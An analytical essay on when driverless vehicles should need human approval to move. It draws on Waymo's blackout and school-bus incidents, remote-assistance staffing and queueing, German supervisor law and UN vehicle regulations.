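The Santa Monica case is weaker evidence for requiring human approval than it first appears. The girl had walked away, so moving the car at once might have been harmless. The NTSB also doesn't explain whether the software needed the employee's permission to move or had no reason to move sooner. But waiting caused no reported harm, and it would have protected the girl if she had been under the car.

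### When the stopping place is dangerous

On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped between the arm of a railway crossing and the tracks as a train passed. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports Waymo's explanation that the warning lights had just begun to flash, and that the car calculated it might be hit from behind if it braked hard enough to stop before the arm. It therefore braked more gently and stopped beyond the arm.

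Waymo said the car was more than 2.5 m from the tracks and in no danger from the train. Texas advises drivers to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 m) from the nearest rail, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*. A train overhangs its track by nearly a metre on each side, so the gap may have been little more than 1.5 m. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it ran more tests, although it said its cars had handled more than 300 of them without a problem.

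If the car had stopped a few metres further on, it would have been on the tracks, and standing still would have been the worst thing it could do. A rule that a car must always get permission to move after an emergency stop would keep it there until someone responded. US crossings normally give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train. That is enough for a remote worker who connects within 5 seconds, but remote staff can take much longer when many cars need help at once.

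Braking before an impact and moving after one should therefore need different permissions. A car has to brake without waiting for approval, but once it has stopped, it normally has time to request approval before moving. What it should do if nobody replies depends on what it hit and where it has stopped. After a scrape with another vehicle, with no one on foot nearby, it could give a remote worker perhaps 20 seconds to veto pulling over, then clear the lane if nobody replied. After contact with a person, or with something it cannot identify, it should stay put until someone has looked at the video and approved the move.

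A car on railway tracks should drive clear at once if it has hit nothing. If someone may be under the car, both moving and waiting could kill them. In that case, the car should immediately call the emergency services and a remote worker, and its designers must decide in advance what it will do if a train arrives before anyone responds.

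## Waymo's confirmation checks in the 2025 blackout and at a school bus

A car that requests confirmation before moving off depends on someone answering quickly and correctly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many of Waymo's robotaxis requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that some of them blocked the road while they waited. About three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, sent a remote worker a question about it, received a wrong answer and drove past while pupils were boarding.

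In both incidents, Waymo's cars were waiting for a person's answer before they moved. The incidents produced unusually detailed public evidence of how this works in a large fleet, although crossing a junction or passing a bus isn't an emergency manoeuvre.

### What the car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the software encounters something ambiguous, the car sends a question to a remote worker, whom Waymo calls an agent. According to ABC15, an Arizona television station, the questions can be multiple-choice, and agents can look through the car's cameras. Some requests are routine, such as checking whether the car is clean. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* explains that in harder cases, the agent may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

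Much of what is known comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. His office published their replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

According to Waymo's letter, agents wait in a common pool for requests from the cars rather than watching them. On average, a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds". The software stays in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before the agent replies. It sends some requests only as a precaution, even though it could confidently proceed. The car does not need an agent to brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

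A Waymo car that stays at a junction until an agent replies needs authorisation in practice, even though Waymo's agents officially only give advice. Two other companies, in their letters, describe something closer to approval. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and propose a plan, which the agent approves or replaces.

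The letters also describe different procedures for a vehicle that is waiting for help. An Aurora truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A Motional car stays where it has stopped, and the company may send someone to it. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says it has never used the tool outside training.

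The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks the waiting state should affect how a vehicle is classified. On the engineers' standard scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state by itself, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Waymo calls its system level 4. Smith has also pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify.

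### Signal delays and staffing

In his inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey gave a lot of attention to the signal delay between the car and the agent. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) collects the companies' figures.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 0.10 to 0.14 s | 0.5 s |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 0.15 s | not stated |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 0.25 s | not stated |
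| Nuro | 0.2 s | not stated |
| Motional | 0.3 s to the agent, 0.08 s back | not stated |
| Zoox | not stated | 0.33 s |
| Aurora and Tesla | not stated | not stated |

Markey's office warns that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Remote driving needs constant small corrections, but an agent answering a question about a stationary car doesn't have to make any. The office also objects that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from the Philippines than from within the US. That adds 0.2 seconds to a question and its answer. If the agent needs 20 seconds to look at the scene and reply (an assumed figure, because Waymo doesn't publish one), the extra delay lengthens the check by 1%.

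The number of agents matters far more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and only a US team handles collisions and talks to the police. At 20 seconds a check, 70 agents can answer 210 requests a minute, enough for each car to send one about every 14 minutes.

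None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars request help. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its software drives, because most requests resolve themselves. That is reasonable, but an outsider would still need the number to judge whether 70 agents are enough.

### The blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

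Sometimes, however, a car requested an agent's confirmation that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. The blackout caused a surge of requests, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a Waymo representative at first refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled or give them a timeline of events, calling both trade secrets. At a San Francisco city committee hearing on 2 March 2026, it emerged that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

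A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stoppages with cars.

According to SFCTA's account of the hearing, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

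City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the committee that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the backlog delayed people who were calling because a car was in the way. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called for the hearing, contrasted the wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

### How the requests pile up

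Suppose again that each check takes 20 seconds, so that 70 agents clear 210 requests a minute. If the cars send 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute and reaches 900 after ten minutes. A car that sends a request at that point waits about 4.3 minutes (900/210). If requests then fall to 150 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because a stopped car already waiting for a response sends no new request. Only about 800 cars entered the blackout area, so 900 could not have been waiting at once. If all 800 had sent requests at the same moment, the last would have received a response in under 4 minutes.

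However, Waymo's figures do not fit a simple shortage of agents. The 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute over the 11 hours from noon. Even if they had all fallen within a single hour and each had needed a check, there would have been 117 requests a minute, or 143 with the 1,593 stoppages counted as further requests. At 20 seconds per request, 70 agents could have handled 210 a minute.

Something else must have gone wrong. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were on duty that day, and the figure of 70 dates from two months later. Not all of them would have been available for San Francisco, since the same pool serves other cities and agents can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them to handle. Checks may also have taken much longer than usual, since judging when a car can cross is harder at a junction full of confused drivers. At five minutes per check, 70 agents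 would clear only 14 requests a minute.

Smith suggested other causes soon after the blackout, but said he was speculating. The cars may have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests may have handled the overload badly. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so a car that one agent had cleared to go might have remained stuck until another agent dealt with the car in front. Each of these would make the queue longer than expected from the number of agents.

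### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo staffs its remote assistance based on past requests by city and time of day and on forecasts of trips and mileage. This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons. If 3,000 cars each request help once every 20 minutes on average, they send 150 requests a minute. If each check takes 20 seconds, those requests keep 50 agents busy on average. The number of busy agents typically varies by about 7 in either direction (the square root of 50), so with 70 on duty, all of them are busy less than 1% of the time.

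During a power cut, hundreds of cars request confirmation for the same reason. If 800 of the 3,000 cars now do so every two minutes, they send 400 requests a minute, while the other 2,200 still send 110. Answering all of them promptly takes about 170 agents. A team with plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day would therefore have less than half the agents needed during the blackout.

A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem either. When requests are independent, their random variation grows only with the square root of the number of cars, so a large company needs fewer spare agents per car than a small one. But a blackout affects many cars at once, so the surge in requests grows in proportion to the number of cars in the area.

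The earlier model treated each decision separately, so L, the share of the harm that delay makes unavoidable, depended on the hazard and on how fast one person answered. In a fleet, L also depends on how many other cars are waiting for confirmation, and much of the harm from waiting falls on people outside the cars, such as whoever needed the ambulance. A check that is sensible for one car can therefore be harmful when 800 cars use it.

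### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs that tell drivers to stop. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop because the road has no physical divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed.

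An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and no one was hurt in a collision.

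The NTSB released these findings as preliminary on 3 March 2026. In September it still described them as preliminary and had not issued a final report or probable cause. It has not explained why the agent answered "No".

The car had been right to stop, and it endangered nobody while it stood still. It needed only to wait until the bus folded its stop arms away, which would have settled the question without an agent. The human check made the outcome worse because the car treated "No" as permission to go.

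All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, but mostly for advice on questions the car could not settle itself. In Austin, the car asked because its software was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A car can much more easily check whether a suggested path is clear. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a path an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist whatever the agent said.

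The senator's office also wonders whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, where Waymo's usual delay is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who need only a local licence.

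### Cars that drove on without asking

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and at least some of the earlier cases had a different cause. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how it predicted the behaviour of others, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

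The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. It corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall in December. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested after 19 incidents.

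Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. But the school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo's updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers can also handle stopped buses badly. On East Oltorf Street, five other drivers passed the bus, four of them before anyone at Waymo had answered the car's question. One street doesn't show how people drive on average, though, and testing Waymo's claim would require data on how often its cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus.

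NHTSA reopened the matter a year later. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that on Friday 6 November 2026 the agency began a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if correct, but a car can pass a bus without being cited.

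### Fewer checks or more agents

After the blackout, Waymo decided that its cars should request confirmation less often. It now sends them information about regional power cuts so that they can "navigate more decisively". Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the San Francisco hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. The company also promised a system for ranking urgent problems and better training for hotline staff. It would not say how many cars each agent supports or when it would add capacity.

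For dark signals, fewer checks are probably right. The traffic rule is simple, and the cars had already applied it thousands of times. An agent viewing the junction through the car's cameras may add little to what the sensors detect. Cars that can cross alone also keep working if a disaster cuts the mobile network and agents can't reach them, a possibility Smith raises in his discussion of the blackout.

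Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, which is the main gap in its case. If one check in 1,000 stopped a dangerous crossing, dropping 7,000 checks would allow seven such crossings. That could be worse than a traffic jam, though perhaps not worse than one that delays ambulances and fire engines. Waymo must have the records to estimate this rate, and regulators could ask for it.

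Hiring more agents is a weaker remedy for blackouts. In the invented example, Waymo would need 170 agents instead of 70, and most of the extra ones would have nothing to do on a normal day. Training other employees to step in during emergencies would be cheaper, but they would have little practice. More staff would help when unrelated requests happen to arrive together. They would also keep the hotline open, so that firefighters could reach someone who can get a car moved. Waymo told the hearing that it now keeps a line open for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

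A company can also reduce the number of cars in service. Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo says it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, but it could have let them finish their trips while sending no more cars into the area. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Such a rule could take effect automatically, for instance whenever the average wait for an agent exceeds 30 seconds.

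Smith wants planning to go further and include local officials, who deal with the consequences but have little power over the companies. He and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis blocking the road. San Francisco's supervisors made a similar request at the hearing.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was also preparing a bill with standards for where agents work, signal delay, agents' qualifications and what companies must report. The reporting rules would be the most useful part if they made companies disclose how often cars request help and how long they wait for it. A limit on signal delay would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco, and a ban on foreign agents would not have changed the answer from Michigan. The announcement did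 not mention a minimum number of agents or a maximum waiting time. In *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, Andrew Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, objects to the tone of the debate and argues that people should treat cooperation between humans and automated vehicles as normal.

Waymo could keep some checks and change what happens when no answer comes. At a dark junction, the car could request confirmation, then go after 20 seconds without a reply if its sensors showed a clear gap. Remote agents could still block the manoeuvre during that time, but would no longer have to approve it. Overloaded agents would then delay each car by 20 seconds at most. This may not be legal everywhere. German law, for example, requires a person to approve certain manoeuvres.

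If no agent answers the car's question at a school bus, the car should stay where it is. It should also stay if one agent answers "No" while the car's cameras still show something that could be a stop arm. The car could then send the question to a second agent and move only if both answered "No". If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. The extra wait would matter very little, since the bus will soon leave anyway.

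A second opinion can correct a wrong answer from an agent, like the one from Novi, but it can't help when the software passes a school bus without contacting an agent, as it did in autumn 2025. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has made public how many of the remaining incidents involved an agent, so it is unclear whether a second opinion would prevent most of them.

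## Which manoeuvres the law lets a vehicle start by itself

German law requires human approval for some manoeuvres by driverless vehicles. In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let driverless vehicles operate on public roads in approved areas. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls the amendment the first comprehensive national law on the subject. The amendment created the role of *technical supervisor*, a person outside the vehicle who can switch off its autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres.

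The current text of the Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), divides decisions as follows.

| Situation | What the vehicle does | What the supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| A collision threatens | Avoids it or reduces the harm | Nothing |
| It can continue only by breaking a traffic rule | Goes to a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data | Whether to release the manoeuvre |
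| It cannot handle the driving for some other reason | Asks for a manoeuvre, then carries it out itself | Which manoeuvre to specify |
| The supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone | Refuses and goes to a minimal risk condition | Nothing |
| It has a serious fault, loses its radio link or reaches the edge of its area | Goes to a minimal risk condition | What happens next |

The vehicle never needs approval to avoid a collision. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance made under the Act, requires the vehicle to detect people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, and carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. If some harm is unavoidable, human life takes priority, and the vehicle may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. Kriebitz and colleagues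 point out that the Act doesn't define these characteristics, so it is unclear whether a vehicle may favour a pedestrian who obeys the traffic rules over a jaywalker.

A minimal risk condition has a stricter meaning in law than in engineering. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, with its hazard lights on, to protect its occupants and everyone else as much as possible. Smith wants this kind of minimum standard.

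The supervisor is not a substitute driver and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The ministry says it introduced the role to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and a later UN resolution, particularly on switching vehicles off. Kriebitz and colleagues compare the arrangement to remote control with a kill switch. This is slightly misleading because the vehicle carries out every manoeuvre itself and still has to bring itself to a safe stop when someone switches off its autonomous driving.

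### Passing a broken-down lorry

Suppose a driverless minibus comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a two-lane road with a solid centre line.

1. The minibus brakes and stops without asking anyone.
2. The only way past is across the solid line, which the traffic rules forbid. The minibus therefore goes to a minimal risk condition and switches on its hazard lights.
3. It proposes to pass the lorry on the left, and sends the supervisor data about the scene.
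4. The supervisor must release the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also investigate why the minibus stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result.
5. The minibus passes the lorry under its own control.

The supervisor can sensibly approve crossing the line, but the minibus has to choose when to cross. If it spends 40 m on the wrong side of the road at 20 km/h, it needs about 7 seconds to pass. An oncoming car at 70 km/h covers about 140 m in that time, so the road must be clear for about 180 m. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to examine the video and reply, the oncoming car covers almost 400 m in the meantime, and the gap seen in the video may have closed. The minibus must also still be able to stop or pull back if a car appears.

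This division of work makes sense because a person can recognise that the lorry has broken down and isn't just waiting at a red light, while the sensors can measure an oncoming car's speed much better than someone watching a video. It also avoids the mistake at the school bus in Austin, where the car treated one wrong answer as permission to go.

The rules require supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. But the ordinance's sections on supervisors and vehicle keepers set no maximum response time and no limit on how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. A German operator could therefore have highly qualified supervisors but too few of them in a blackout like San Francisco's.

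Losing the radio link could cause a similar problem. Each vehicle must stop by itself if the link fails, so if a mobile network failed across a city, every driverless vehicle there would have to stop at about the same time. The ordinance deals with part of this problem. If a vehicle in a minimal risk condition endangers or obstructs traffic, the operator must remove it from the road immediately and investigate afterwards. The operator may have to send someone to each vehicle.

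The German rules would probably not have stopped the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian. They require the investigation before the supervisor ends a minimal risk condition, but the Cruise car moved while it was still searching for a place to stop, and the Act lets a vehicle make that move by itself. The vehicle's duty to avoid harm applies throughout, but it would not have helped once the software had lost track of the woman under the car.

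There is little experience of how well the release procedure works. In June 2024, the ministry's list of approvals included 91 systems on trial, about ten of them at level 4, but no full operating permits. Trials of driverless vehicles require a supervisor on site, so they provide little evidence about remote approval.

### Who starts a lane change

The main international rules for cars with a driver come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed for long stretches while the driver supervises, and it distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre.

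| Kind of manoeuvre | Who starts it | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a request from the system | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The system starts it after giving the driver enough notice to react | The car carries it out |

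A driver-confirmed manoeuvre thus requires authorisation, while a system-initiated manoeuvre gives the driver something closer to a veto window. The driver can also override the system at any time, and carmakers must allow for reaction times so that intervening halfway through a lane change can still be safe.

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so braking within the lane needs no confirmation. If the system detects a risk of collision, it must aim to avoid the collision or make it less severe. While the system is active, it also may not switch off the car's automatic emergency braking, so these cars cannot be set up the way Uber set up its Volvo.

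Even after the driver confirms a lane change, the system must not start it unless the path is free and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. The driver's permission therefore lapses when the situation changes, which handles slow answers better than a simple "approve" button would. The system also may not propose crossing a line that traffic is forbidden to cross. A German driverless minibus behind the broken-down lorry could propose crossing the solid line, but an assistance system could not.

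If the driver stops responding, the system must give a series of warnings and then bring the car to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can make driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must then be able to move to a slower or emergency lane, if this is possible and safe. It can do this without the driver's confirmation, even if it normally needs confirmation to change lanes.

The driver remains responsible in all three cases. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself, but not when the driver starts one. The regulation states that even system-initiated manoeuvres may not comply fully in every country, and it relies on the driver's involvement to compensate. Drivers must therefore catch mistakes in manoeuvres they did not choose, which is harder than checking their own decisions.

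The original text took effect on 22 September 2024. It mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the paragraph for their detailed requirements blank. The 01 and 02 series of amendments followed. During this process, the drafters removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres from one of the texts, and Norway entered a reservation because it thought the extensions made driver assistance too similar to automated driving.

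Norway's worry has some basis, because a car that decides when to change lanes looks to its driver much like a car that drives itself, and the regulation's introduction warns that people supervise a system less as it gets better. However, the amendments do not change who is responsible. The manoeuvres a car may make depend on the series under which it was approved, so older models may still need the driver's permission before changing lanes. The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 171 among those that could be modified in June 2026. Such changes usually take about six months to come into force.

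### When braking becomes an emergency

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road. The regulation's introduction, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". The regulation originally allowed the system only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

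The regulation requires an *emergency manoeuvre* when there is an imminent risk of a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) approaches a stationary lorry. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 27.8²/10, or 77 m, to stop. The car can slow down normally if the lorry is further away than that, but at shorter distances the system must brake as hard as necessary, up to the full power of the brakes.

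At 77 m, the collision is 2.8 seconds away. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² could start braking about a second later and still stop. The limit therefore leaves a little time for the brakes to build up force, but not enough for a driver who needs 2.25 seconds to take over.

The system may also brake more gently without the driver's authorisation, because it already controls the speed. The 5 m/s² limit determines when it has to act and when it may stop. Once an emergency manoeuvre has begun, it must continue until the risk has passed or the driver switches the system off. The system may reduce or ignore any driver input that would cause an imminent collision, which Inagaki would call hard protection.

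Uber's software in Tempe had a similar limit, 7 m/s², but exceeding it made the car withhold braking for a second, whereas exceeding the limit in Regulation 157 obliges the car to brake. Both limits measure how urgent a hazard is but do not establish that it is real.

The system may also swerve, but the original text of Regulation 157 does not let it cross a lane marking. German law sets no such explicit limit for driverless vehicles, which must obey traffic rules but also avoid accidents and put human life first. If a child runs out and the only way to avoid hitting the child is to cross a solid line, a driverless minibus in Germany should presumably cross it if the other lane is clear. A car under the original Regulation 157 would have to brake and stay in its lane, even if it hit the child. The stricter rule made more sense for a system limited to 60 km/h on motorways, where pedestrians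 are rare and swerving into the next lane can cause another crash.

When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it usually has more time than in an emergency. It signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts to bring the car to a stop. It can start an emergency manoeuvre without first signalling the driver or waiting.

### The 2026 UN regulation and its safety case

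On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Its central standard is that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

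This standard makes it almost impossible to require approval for emergency braking. A competent driver brakes for a pedestrian who steps out, and a system that had to wait for approval would do worse. Regulation 171 also defines an automated driving system as one that can handle every situation reasonably expected in its area of use without further input from the driver. Under the new rules, some vehicles may have a *fallback user*, whom the system can ask to take over, but if that person fails to respond, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The drafters were still changing the fallback requirements shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

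The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than the US braking standard does. The manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitor and report how its vehicles perform in use. Auditors examine how the company manages safety.

A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its vehicle never moves off after a collision while someone could be underneath. The manufacturer would need evidence for each smaller claim this depends on, such as that the vehicle detects every impact, can tell where the impact occurred, and stays still when it is unsure. An auditor could then ask what happens if the software loses track of the person just before impact. Cruise's rule for side collisions should have failed this test, because it depended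 on the software locating the impact correctly.

A safety case can cover rare events that no standard test includes, and it can account for needless braking as well as missed hazards. But its reliability depends on the people who check it. An auditor who doesn't think of the person under the car will approve the same flaw that the engineers overlooked. With a fixed test, every company has to meet the same number, and outsiders can repeat the measurement.

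UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after its adoption. January 2027 seems more likely, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. For example, Regulation 157 was adopted in June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021, according to Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries with a different approval system, such as the United States, but it becomes binding only through national legislation. The German ministry called Germany's own act an interim solution until international rules arrived, so the requirement for a supervisor's release may eventually change.

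The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also rules out requiring human approval for emergency braking, though less directly. It counts a vehicle as driving itself only if equipment controls it and nobody monitors it with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needed a person's permission to brake for a pedestrian could hardly qualify. Self-driving vehicles must also be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in 2027.

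### Making way for an ambulance

These laws let a vehicle act immediately to avoid a collision, but German law requires approval before a stopped vehicle departs from the traffic rules. The cost model supports this division, since a vehicle stopped behind a broken-down lorry usually loses only time by waiting. Lane changes fall between these two cases, which may be why Regulation 171 has three ways of starting them.

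Clearing the way for an ambulance doesn't clearly belong to either group. Suppose a driverless car is first in line at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car could let the ambulance through by rolling 3 m past the stop line and pulling to one side. No collision is imminent, so the rules on accident avoidance don't clearly apply. But a delay can harm the patient, though not anyone in or near the car.

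German traffic rules require other road users to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren. A driverless car waiting at a red light may have to cross it to let an ambulance through. If the duty to clear the way takes precedence over the red light, the car is obeying the rules and can move without approval. If it doesn't, the car would be breaking a rule, so it must go to a minimal risk condition, propose the manoeuvre to its supervisor and wait in front of the ambulance with its hazard lights on. If each answer took 20 seconds, the delay would be minor at one junction but serious over several. In a blackout, the supervisor might take much longer to answer.

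The better reading is that the car may move by itself if its sensors show that the junction is clear. A human driver would do the same, and the sensors are well suited to checking for crossing traffic over such a short distance. The manoeuvre is also easy to describe in advance, so regulators could approve it once for all vehicles instead of having a supervisor approve it each time. For example, they could limit it to walking pace and a few metres beyond the line.

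Draft guidance to the new UN rules discusses how vehicles should respond to lights, sirens and instructions to move aside, but it creates no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. The guidance was still due for restructuring in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A car should not roll past a red light just because it mistook music from an open window for a siren. It could move only when it detects both a siren and flashing lights, and ask a supervisor if it detects only one of them.

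### Who is liable for the answer

In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper, usually the company that operates it, is liable for deaths, injuries and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, even if nobody was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake. Library of Congress' *Germany* explains that the keeper must also insure the supervisor against liability. The supervisor can also be liable, but only if at fault, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

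Who ultimately bears the cost depends on what went wrong with the approval:

- **Refusal.** A supervisor is right to refuse if the data are too poor to judge the situation or the manoeuvre would endanger traffic. Refusing a safe manoeuvre without good reason breaches the duty to release it, but the usual result is a delay, for which compensation is much less likely than for an injury.
- **Wrong approval.** If the minibus hits an oncoming car while passing the lorry, the keeper is liable to the victims. The supervisor may share the blame for ignoring something visible in the data. The manufacturer may do so too, because the vehicle should have detected the oncoming car and not pulled out.
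- **Late approval.** The vehicle must ask in good time, and the supervisor must respond to its request. The keeper has to make sure the supervisor's tasks get done, so if the answer is late because one person has too many vehicles, the fault lies mainly with the keeper.

A supervisor who approves a bad manoeuvre risks much more blame than one who refuses a good one. This could make supervisors too cautious, especially when the harm from waiting falls on someone they cannot see, such as a patient in an ambulance two streets away. If that patient dies, the family would have to show that the delay caused the death, which is often impossible.

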